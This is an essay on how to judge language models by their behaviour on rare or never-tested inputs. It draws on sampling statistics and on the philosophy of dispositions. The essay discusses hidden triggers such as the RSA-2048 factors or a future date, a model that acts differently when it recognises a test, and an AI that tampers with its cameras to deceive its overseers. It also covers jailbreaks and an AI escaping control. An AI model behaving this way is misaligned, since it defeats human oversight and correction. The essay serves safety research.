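# Judging AI systems by their behaviour on rare or never-seen inputs

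## Why testing leaves most inputs untried

AI companies usually test a language model for safety before releasing it. Evaluators judge its responses to a collection of inputs and infer how it will behave in public use. An evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a model in use may process billions of queries every day, according to Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. A verdict such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon" is therefore mostly a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. Some of those inputs will turn up in the first hour of real use, and researchers disagree about whether to count the ones that never will.

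### From weights to answers

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers often set the weights in two stages, as *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains. First they train the model to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. Then they train it towards good responses and add constraints against kinds of answer they consider harmful or dangerous. After that the weights stay fixed until the developer updates them, and many running copies can share them.

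A model's context, or input, is everything it reads before it answers. This includes the user's message, the earlier conversation, any documents or tool results, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the operator sends with every query. Users often see only part of this context.

The model generates an answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the context. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the original context and the tokens before it. The weights and the context therefore determine a probability for every possible answer, including answers that the model almost never gives. These probabilities make up the output distribution for that context, and drawing an answer from it is called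 sampling.

This is why two people who ask the same question can get different answers. Developers can reduce the variation with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time but in practice usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

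The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the load, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The fix slowed the model down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the same job took 42 seconds instead of 26. On most services, then, the same context can produce different answers even at the setting that should prevent this.

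Some of those answers may be unacceptable. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an answer shows the unwanted behaviour under test. If it does, the answer is a failure. The failure probability of a context is the chance that one answer sampled in that context is a failure:

Q(c) = P[h(x, c) = 1]

Here c is the context, x is an answer drawn from the model's output distribution for c, and h is the grader's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this quantity query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

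*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that produces no failures in a few samples may still have a failure probability above zero. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available, safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any trick wording. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. More sampling could also change how the models ranked, as when a Llama model that at first looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B looked less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

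These counts depend on an automatic grader, and even rare grading errors matter over 10,000 tries per request. If the grader mistakenly flagged two in every 100,000 harmless answers, about 18% of the requests would show a "failure". That error rate could account for Olmo's entire figure, but not for Llama's 74%. All five models are also small compared with those that companies now sell, so the percentages probably do not carry over to the larger models.

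*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports experiments that repeated identical prompts at several temperatures. About 94.6% of answers had no failure at temperature zero, compared with 92.4% at temperature one. Some failures appeared in every configuration, so lowering the temperature did not eliminate them.

### The test and the traffic

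An evaluation set is the finite sample of contexts on which people test a system. The deployment distribution is the mix of contexts the system meets in real use, with their frequencies. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, or about 30,000 a second. At that rate, an evaluation set of 10,000 inputs equals about a third of a second of traffic. By August 2026, more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

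A small sample can be informative if it is random. Pollsters learn a good deal about a country from a thousand people chosen at random. But evaluation sets are seldom random samples of real use. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests because its designers wanted to know how models handle them. That is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, but the resulting percentage is not the share of failures among ordinary users' conversations.

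Learning what the deployment distribution looks like takes a research project. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and had automatic classifiers sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. That 1.9% amounts to some 50 million messages a day, but a random evaluation set of 1,000 messages would contain about 19 such messages.

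The mix of requests also changes after testing ends. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. By OpenAI's count, the share of messages that involve images and other media rose to 7.8% after a new image model came out in April 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out companies' accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

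A list of topics is much coarser than a list of contexts, because two messages on the same topic can reach the model with different system prompts, documents and tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may behave differently if it has memory, access to tools or a role to play, and that no laboratory can test every possible deployment context.

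Real use also covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 different strings of twenty words. Most are gibberish, but a year of ChatGPT traffic at the 2025 rate is only about 10^12 messages. Untried inputs therefore include some that users will send and a far larger number that nobody ever will.

### Rare contexts and rare answers

A failure can be rare because the context is rare, or because the answer is rare in a common context. Angell and colleagues observe that safety testers have mostly focused on contexts, by collecting varied prompts or searching for harmful ones, and have sampled only one or a few answers to each prompt.

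A rare context can be as ordinary as a school arithmetic problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used word problems as templates and varied the numbers. In one template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, kept going wrong at 35 × 43. In another, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, at a low reasoning setting, failed at a simple multiplication when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The same numbers led to the same error across many attempts. A pupil whose homework contains them will probably get a wrong answer even after asking again, while a classmate with different numbers may notice no problem.

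A few such contexts become famous. In 2025 people found that asking ChatGPT about a seahorse emoji could set off a long run of wrong emojis and self-corrections, and Futurism's *In Its Confusion* describes a similar reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* confirms that Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has never included a seahorse. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a comparison by the software vendor Opper, five later models, including GPT-5.4, all answered correctly. A failure of this kind is specific to one set of weights and may not occur in the next.

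The earlier question about Feynman shows how a common question can get a rare answer. Eight of 1,000 responses gave the less common version, though both versions were true because Queens is part of New York City. If the less common version had been false, a tester who asked once would have missed it 99.2% of the time, while about eight of every 1,000 people asking would have read it.

A model's overall failure rate depends on both kinds of rarity. If D(c) is the share of real use that context c makes up, and Q(c) is the probability of failure in that context, the overall rate is the sum of D(c) × Q(c) over all contexts. Very different models can have the same overall rate. A brittle model might always fail in contexts that make up one millionth of its use and never fail elsewhere, while an erratic model might fail with probability one in a million in every context. Both fail once per million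 queries on average.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 contexts at random from real use and samples 10,000 answers in each, for ten million answers in all. The evaluator should expect about ten failures from the erratic model, but has a 99.9% chance of seeing none from the brittle model. The sample almost certainly includes none of the contexts where the brittle model fails, and sampling more answers in the others does not help. Testing ten million different contexts with one answer each would turn up about ten failures in either model, but the evaluator would need ten million realistic contexts.

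Real models mix the two patterns. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. A model's behaviour on a tested prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on an untested paraphrase.

### One in a million, many times over

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query and receives a million queries a day. It will fail once a day on average, though not necessarily every day. If the queries are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%. Over a week, the expected number of failures is seven and the chance of at least one is 99.9%.

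Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote, with n for the number of queries and ε for the failure probability. They approximate the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, by nε, which equals one here. This approximation works only when nε is well below one. When nε equals one, using it confuses the expected number of failures with the probability of at least one.

The 63% figure also depends on queries failing independently. If failures cluster, as when a pupil gives the brittle model the same bad homework problem five times, the average can still be one a day, but more days will have none.

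A model that failed once in a million answers would fail about 2,600 times a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume. An evaluator who collected 10,000 independent answers from the same model would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Seeing none is some evidence of safety, and statistical bounds quantify how much, but the result could easily come from a model that would fail thousands of times a day in use.

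How much untried inputs matter depends on how serious a failure would be. A few thousand wrong multiplications are a nuisance, but Anthropic is concerned with cases where a single failure could be catastrophic. It gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safety training, which might fail thousands of times in an evaluation and then work after a million attempts in real use.

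Anyone judging such a system faces two questions. First, if a model would misbehave in a context that nobody has given it, and perhaps nobody ever will, is that a reason to call the model unsafe? Second, how could anyone know what it would do in that context, given that evaluators can try so few of the possible inputs?

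## What it means for a system to be disposed to misbehave

A claim about what a model would do in a context it has never been given is a claim about a disposition. A disposition is what a thing would do, or tends to do, in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such claims mean. Most of their examples are glasses and wires, but the same problems come up when people disagree about whether a model is safe.

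### The simple analysis and its exceptions

The simplest account is the conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M were C to occur.

Here C is the stimulus, such as a blow, and M is the response, such as breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. It implies that a model is disposed to give bomb-making instructions in a context if it would give them there. In some cases, however, the disposition can be present without the conditional being true, or the reverse.

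C. B. Martin's counterexample (1994) is a device called an electro-fink. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire, detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before the conductor touches it. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, even though it is currently dead. The device can also work in reverse, switching off a live wire whenever something is about to touch it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, notes that this reverse version could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. A fink adds or removes the disposition when the stimulus arrives. It has time to do this because dispositions usually take time to show themselves (Bird 2004); a poison, for example, has to interact with the body before it causes illness.

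A server could be finkish in the same way. Suppose it holds a model that would explain how to make a nerve agent, and monitoring software checks each request before it reaches the model. If a request concerns chemical weapons, the software replaces the model with a safer one. The server holds the dangerous model now, but anyone who asked it how to make a nerve agent would get a refusal.

A hidden trigger is a specific input feature that switches a model to bad behaviour it shows nowhere else. It changes the context but not the weights, so the model was disposed all along to misbehave when the trigger appeared. Although a trigger may look like a fink, it isn't one, because a fink changes the disposition itself.

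A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. The standard example, from Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998), is a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, because the packing would absorb the blow. Bird calls masks antidotes, after the case of poison. *Teleological Dispositions* observes that a poison may already be killing someone who can still be saved by the antidote.

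Suppose a filter checks a model's answer as the model writes it and stops the answer at the first dangerous line. The filter masks a disposition to give complete dangerous instructions, because the same weights would produce the rest if the filter were removed. But if the unwanted behaviour is writing even one dangerous line, the filter acts too late to mask it. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether this model misbehaves only because they count different responses as misbehaviour.

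Mimics produce the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the sound brings over a man who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart. The dish ends up broken whenever someone strikes it, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a coding assistant might call a tool that is meant to list the files in a folder but has a bug that deletes them. The files would be deleted every time, although the model has no disposition to delete files.

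However, something can be disposed to cause harm, and not merely mimic that disposition, even if it causes the harm indirectly. Lewis points out that HIV kills mainly by weakening the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus. An assistant that hands a destructive job to another program is more like HIV than like a mimic, so the indirect route is not a reason to deny that it is disposed to misbehave.

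### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the conditional but added the condition that the thing does not change too soon. A fragile glass has some property, such as its molecular structure, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking. Lewis called this property the causal basis of the disposition. On his revised analysis, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Lewis also required B to be everything that x itself contributes to the cause.

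Lewis's analysis deals with finks. A live wire attached to a circuit-breaker is still live, because it would conduct if it kept its free electrons. Similarly, the server from the earlier example is disposed to explain nerve agents, because it would do so if the dangerous weights stayed loaded. Lewis held only B fixed, not all of the thing's intrinsic properties, because a glass that could not bend or vibrate at all would never break.

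Masks are harder to account for, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis thought this might be only a difference in how people describe the same facts. One person might say that a poison is disposed to kill but an antidote masks the disposition, while another says that it is disposed to kill when taken without an antidote. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen go further and deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's view that dispositions are intrinsic, because an identical glass without packing clearly is disposed to break.

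Lewis defended that view with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, the protection a filter provides is a disposition of the filter, or of the model and filter together, but not of the weights.

### Achilles' heels

Another way to defend the conditional analysis is to describe the stimulus in more detail. "Fragile" might mean disposed to break when dropped from one metre, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through air of a stated density. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that analyses designed to avoid finks and masks still face other problems, including one they call Achilles' heels.

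Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, discusses an example from other authors. A sturdy concrete block withstands heavy forces but has one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. A detailed definition of "fragile" might happen to specify exactly those conditions, yet nobody would call the block fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass may survive one very particular fall but break in all the others, and it is still fragile.

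Fragility also comes in degrees, whereas a conditional is either true or false. And some dispositions have no particular stimulus. A talkative person, for example, talks when happy or sad, in company or alone.

Manley and Wasserman therefore replace the single conditional with a proportion:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if, among all the specific ways in which C could occur, x would M in a suitable proportion.

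They call each of these specific ways, such as one exact fall, a C-case. The crystal glass breaks in many of these cases and the concrete block in almost none. A suitable proportion need not be a majority. They imagine a man named Fred who becomes violent on about one evening in three, which is enough to make him disposed to violence in the evening.

### One context in a trillion

Suppose a model can receive a trillion different contexts, and it always gives dangerous instructions in one of them and never in the others. If every context counts equally, its failure rate is one in a trillion, and it seems to resemble the concrete block.

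But there is no obvious reason to count every context equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty with the proportion account. Some cases are closer to what actually happens than others, and it is hard to say how much more they should count. There may also be infinitely many cases, which makes it unclear what a proportion of them would be. This last problem does not arise for a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length, because it has finitely many possible contexts.

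Counting all possible contexts equally gives absurd results, because nearly all of them are gibberish. A model could give dangerous instructions in reply to every readable request for them and still misbehave in a negligible share of contexts.

An evaluator could instead weight each context by how often people use it. The table below does this for the trillion-context model, assuming ChatGPT's June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day.

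| How contexts count | Share of the bad context | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1 in a trillion | About one a year |
| By use, if the context is a common question | 1 in 1,000 | About 2.6 million a day |
| By use, if nobody ever sends it | 0 | None |
| By use, after some people learn of it and send it deliberately | 1 in a million | About 2,600 a day |

The model is the same in every row, but on the proportion account, whether it is disposed to give dangerous instructions depends on which row the evaluator has in mind.

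The answer also depends on what proportion counts as suitable, and Vetter complains that Manley and Wasserman never explain what it should be suitable for. She estimates that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70% of cases where someone drops it. If the cases include every situation, such as sitting safely in a cupboard, the figure may be below 1%. Anyone who uses the proportion account to call a model safe therefore has to state how they count contexts and how much failure is too much.

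### A model's disposition as a map

Real models sample their answers, so a model can fail on one occasion and not on another in the same context. The discussion so far has ignored this possibility. Vetter raises a similar problem for physical things. Imagine an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every possible fall. It is surely fragile, but there is no fall in which we can strictly say it would break. In *Minkish dispositions*, Alan Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if the thing that has it might not show it when the stimulus occurs.

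A language model's chances are easier to write down than a glass's. Once the weights and the sampling settings are fixed, each context c has an output distribution. The model's disposition can be defined as the map that takes every context to its output distribution:

f(c) = P(· | c) for every context c

The dot stands for any possible answer. In practice, the rounding effects that Thinking Machines found can slightly change the probabilities a model assigns to answers in the same context. For a model that uses tools, the answers include its actions. Each tool result becomes part of the next context, so a long task takes the model through many contexts.

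A grader reduces each output distribution to one number, the failure probability Q(c). The result is like a table with one row for every possible context. Since nobody can fill in the whole table, evaluators usually aim for a summary. One summary is the overall failure rate from the previous section, an average over a stated distribution of contexts D:

A = sum over all c of D(c) × Q(c)

Another is the worst value over a stated set of contexts S:

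W = the largest Q(c) for any c in S

The average and the worst value can differ enormously. The brittle and erratic models from the previous section both have an average of one in a million, but over the contexts in use, the brittle model's worst value is 1 and the erratic model's is one in a million.

If the failure probability is at most one in a million in every context in a set, the average over that set is also at most one in a million, however people's use shifts among those contexts. An average gives much weaker information about single contexts. Each context adds its share of use times its failure probability to the average, so its failure probability cannot exceed the average divided by its share of use. With an average of one in a million, a system can fail at most one time in a thousand in a context that makes up a thousandth of use, but it could fail every time in a context that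 makes up less than a millionth.

The map also helps with a disagreement about how to allow for chance. Manley and Wasserman suggest counting the cases in which the thing would probably respond. Vetter notes that this requires two thresholds, one for the share of cases and one for the probability within each case. She prefers to divide the cases so finely that each one settles how chance turns out, which leaves a single proportion. For a model, that proportion is the average A. Vetter argues that we should prefer the simpler account unless the extra threshold explains something.

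For language models it does. Vetter's single proportion is the same for the brittle and the erratic model. Suppose instead that a model counts as disposed to fail if its failure probability is at least one half in at least one ten-millionth of its use. Only the brittle model then qualifies. This distinction is useful because a developer could fix the brittle model by finding a few bad contexts, whereas the erratic model has no such contexts.

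### Disposition and capability

A model may be able to do something that it hardly ever does. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, draws a similar distinction for people, between what someone can do across a wide range of circumstances and what they can do in their present ones. A man tied to a chair can still have the ability to walk, and a singer who freezes in front of her aunt still has the ability to sing.

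A model's capability is what it can do in some suitable context, whereas its disposition includes how often it does so across all contexts. A model might write working malware when a security company's system prompt authorises it and refuse everyone else. It is capable of writing malware but has almost no disposition to do so in ordinary use. A small model might readily answer a question about nerve agents but get the chemistry wrong, so it is disposed to help without being capable of helping much. An evaluation that reports only refusals would make the small model look more dangerous, although the first model could do more damage if someone copied the authorised prompt.

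Capability has the same mathematical form as a worst value, but the evaluator replaces the grader with a check for success and looks for the context where success is most likely. The worst value for misbehaviour therefore changes meaning as the set S grows. It measures how badly the model behaves in normal use when S contains only ordinary requests, and comes close to measuring what anyone could make the model do as S expands to every possible context.

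According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vetter argues in later work that a disposition is closer to "x can break" than to "x would break if struck", though she still requires x to break in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases. On her view, the difference between what a model can do and what it is disposed to do is largely one of degree.

### When a pattern of responses is a motive

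People who worry that a model is scheming usually think it is pursuing a goal, not just that it fails in certain contexts. Whether a pattern of responses could amount to a motive depends on what beliefs and desires are.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe or want something is to have the right dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote two versions in *AI Wellbeing*. According to Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on his view, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus holds that a person believes something if, given their desires, needs and surroundings, they are disposed to act as if it were so.

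Under these definitions, a single bad answer does not amount to a motive. A model with a motive to avoid replacement would understate its abilities where that would delay replacement, exaggerate them where that worked better, and stop doing either if it learned that nobody planned to replace it. The trillion-context model shows no such pattern, because its one failure does not vary with what would serve any goal.

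Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for such patterns in language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, a person had written the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party into one agent's initial description. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behaviour is very hard to explain without mentioning the goal. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on any viable theory that looks only at how a system acts and processes information. But because the goal came from the description, the case is better evidence that the model pursues goals it finds in its context than that its weights contain a goal.

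Other theories of belief and desire require more. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his account a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case. Representationalists, probably the majority of philosophers of mind according to Schwitzgebel, hold that beliefs and desires depend on what is inside the system as well as on how it responds.

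A common objection to inferring motives from behaviour is that the same behaviour can fit more than one motive. Stalnaker's definitions make this easy to see, because they define belief and desire in terms of each other. A model that refuses every request for help with weapons may want to prevent harm, or it may want to be released and believe that the requests are tests. The second case involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. If both motives would lead to a refusal every time, observing more refusals cannot show which one the model has.

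One reply is that motives matter for safety because they predict behaviour. The two explanations predict different answers in a context where the model has good evidence that the request is real, and that context is part of the map. If they predicted the same answers in every possible context, the difference between them would never harm a user.

I find this reply convincing only for a model that never changes.

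Two models that gave the same answers in every context could still work differently inside and respond differently when developers retrain them. The map describes one fixed set of weights, so it would not show that difference in advance.

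## Which rare or never-seen inputs should count against a system

Any summary of a model's behaviour, whether an average or a worst value, depends on which contexts it includes. Two evaluators who agree about everything a model would do can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about which contexts matter.

### Four kinds of untried input

Some untried inputs are rare but natural, meaning that nobody designed them to cause trouble and someone will eventually send them. The homework problem containing 35 × 43 was one. Another is a nurse's question about a drug dose for a patient with two uncommon illnesses. Each may turn up once in a billion messages, but there are so many that together they make up a good part of real use. Hardly anyone disputes that they count, in proportion to how often they arise and how much damage a bad answer would do.

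Other inputs are new because something has changed since the test, in the world or in what the system can do. For example, Parliament passes a tax law after a tax assistant's training ends, or a company lets a coding assistant run commands that it could previously only suggest. A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, its best method is to make people happy, and it passes every test. Once it can build molecular machines, it pursues the same goal by filling the world with microscopic smiley faces.

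*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* raises the worry that training may produce a brittle substitute for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let its developers correct it or shut it down. The substitute may look corrigible in tests, but corrigibility is supposed to hold up in new situations and at higher levels of ability, where a substitute would be most likely to fail. Ordinary sampling statistics don't help much here, because a random sample supports conclusions about further cases from the same distribution, and new situations or greater ability change the distribution.

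Adversarial inputs are inputs that people build or select to make a system fail. Examples include a jailbreak, or a photograph of a bird with each pixel lightened or darkened too slightly to see, so that a classifier labels it a bicycle. These inputs almost never arise by accident. How common they become depends on how many people want the system to fail and how well those people share what they find.

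Finally, some inputs may never occur at all. The standard example, from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well unless its context contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody had published the factors when Christiano proposed the example. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but a tester who wanted to trigger the bad behaviour would have to find them, which no known method can do on existing computers. Even a tester who understood the model perfectly, and could point to the part that does the checking, could not produce the input.

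Evan Hubinger generalises the RSA-2048 case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. A model could wait for any condition that is easier to recognise than to create. For example, it could wait for a future date, because text from next year is easy to notice but hard to fake convincingly. Hubinger also thinks it fairly likely that a deployed model will eventually encounter the factors of RSA-2048, because someone will probably publish them. If that happens, the factors belong with the inputs that are new because the world has changed.

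A better example of an input that never occurs uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-512 hash of its context is 512 zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such texts exist, but nobody has proved it or knows how to find one. A random context would have about one chance in 10^154 of producing this hash. Even with as many users as ChatGPT, the model would almost certainly behave well for as long as it was in use.

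### The worst-case standard

In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects any method of training AI if he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, even if that story is unlikely. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what its cameras would record under various plans, shows people the predicted videos, and carries out the plan they like best. In the failure he describes, the AI finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras, so that the recordings look better than any made without tampering could. Christiano thinks this is likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, the possibility is enough to reject the method, so he looks for another.

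He gives practical reasons for working this way. Thinking of one story in which a method fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Simple, extreme cases are easier to reason about than realistic ones, and a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work in the simple cases too. A method that survives also has a good chance of working on future systems whose design nobody can predict. He puts the chance of finding such a method at 25% to 50%.

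The word "plausible" narrows this standard considerably. Christiano describes a story in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom, then notices that the story contradicts itself, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. He replaces that version with a repaired one. His worst case is therefore the worst thing that could happen in a world like ours, rather than the worst thing anyone can describe.

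Several other arguments for worst-case thinking support different conclusions. If an opponent is choosing the input, a low failure rate offers no protection, because the opponent will choose an input that causes failure. The opponent could be the AI itself, if it is cleverer than the ten people who check its plans. If nobody is choosing, the failure rate matters. For example, a training process that produced safe models half the time would give its developer an even chance of getting a safe one. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. Some researchers study bad scenarios because they think their work will make the most difference there, which is a reason to choose a research project but has no bearing on whether a particular model is safe.

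Whether a rare input should count against a system also depends on the stakes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) want good average performance in settings where no single action is catastrophic, but want to avoid worst-case failures where one could be. In the previous section's terms, an evaluator can work with the average A when the stakes are low, but has to worry about the worst value W when they are high.

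W still needs a set of contexts and a definition of failure, and Hubinger takes both from Christiano. They require only that a model always behave acceptably, which is much weaker than requiring it to behave well. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. They also define acceptable behaviour so that requiring it does not make training much harder.

As for the set, testers may describe a situation when they cannot construct it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a legitimate description. "Inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone" is not, because it picks out inputs by their bad result, and no model could be sure of avoiding every input of that sort. Hubinger then goes further and replaces the rule about which descriptions are allowed with a weighting. For a description α, the quantity that matters is

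P(a real input fits α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it does)

If an evaluator thought there was a 5% chance that a model would receive the factors during its working life, and the model was certain to misbehave if it did, inputs of this description alone would create a 5% chance of unacceptable behaviour. For the all-zeros hash, the corresponding chance is practically zero.

### The argument that every model fails

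Suppose an evaluator drops these refinements and counts every possible context. The following objection then applies:

1. For almost any model and almost any bad output, some possible context makes the model produce that output.
2. A model that produces a bad output in any possible context fails the test.
3. So almost every model fails the test.
4. A test that almost every model fails tells us nothing about any of them.

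Many people have raised a version of this objection with Christiano, telling him that any algorithm will surely go badly wrong under some conditions. He replies that such theoretical problems often turn out to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why there is none, though he admits that his optimism rests largely on intuition. But he is defending the search for a better training method, so his reply does not answer the objection when the test is applied to existing models.

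Premise 1 is trivially true if any string of words can be a bad output, because someone can type a vile sentence and ask the model to repeat it. A model that always refused such requests would be of little use for translation or proofreading. Attackers can do more than make a model repeat their words. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, described all machine-learning systems of its time as vulnerable to adversarial attack, including programs that play games better than any human.

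An attacker with access to a model's internals can overwrite the numbers that represent a single token. By one extrapolation, an attacker who controls those numbers at one position can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Users can't enter such numbers through a chat window. Attacks made of real tokens are weaker, and those limited to text a person might plausibly write are more restricted still. The premise is therefore best supported for contexts that no user could supply, and needs separate evidence for each narrower set.

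More evidence is also needed when the bad output is an action that takes many steps. Getting a model to print one sentence about seizing a power station is easy. To carry out the plan, the model would have to keep making harmful choices after each tool result, without returning to ordinary behaviour. An evaluator could count only sustained failures of this kind, which would exclude many simple tricks but not all of them, because a strong enough jailbreak might start a long run of harmful actions in a model that would never have begun one unprompted.

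This suggests a different reply, which disputes premise 2. On this view, we should judge a model's alignment by whether it would behave badly on inputs that nobody chose in order to make it misbehave. Jailbreaks would then not show that a model is misaligned, although they may show that it is unsafe to sell. Proponents of this reply concede that they have no precise definition of a bad context that isn't a jailbreak. One suggestion is to search only among inputs that a language model rates as probable text, but that filter would admit a persuasive, well-written jailbreak and might exclude a garbled error log from a real server.

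A more promising approach is to look at how much of the bad behaviour the context supplies. Two prime numbers contain no instructions for sabotage, so if a model sabotages its user's work on seeing them, the sabotage comes from the weights. A thousand-word prompt with a description of a saboteur and an instruction to play him supplies most of the behaviour. Many cases fall in between, such as an email in an assistant's inbox which mentions that the company will replace the assistant next week. Companies do send such emails, and this one contains no request for bad behaviour or description of it.

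An attacker could forge the same email. If the forgery is perfect, the model receives the same text as it would from an honest sender, so it is equally likely to delete files in either case. An evaluator therefore cannot dismiss a failure merely because somebody went looking for it, and has to ask whether the context could also have arisen innocently.

Premise 4 would be false even if premises 1 and 2 were true. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, but buyers can still compare safes by how long it takes. Evaluators can likewise compare models by how much effort a failure requires, how many contexts lead to it and how much harm it does. Even a test that can't distinguish between models because they all fail it can be a reason to use them all more cautiously. FAR.AI, for example, takes adversarial attacks as a sign that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance,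 which is a problem for safety plans that assume robust components.

### Safety on the inputs that matter

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a narrower standard. He is mainly concerned with "dangerous inputs", contexts in which an AI has a real chance of escaping human control if it tries. By his standard, a safe AI must turn down that chance on every dangerous input it will actually meet, but not on every one that people can imagine. For example, Carlsmith says he is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. His confidence doesn't come from considering every bizarre situation in which Bob might kill him.

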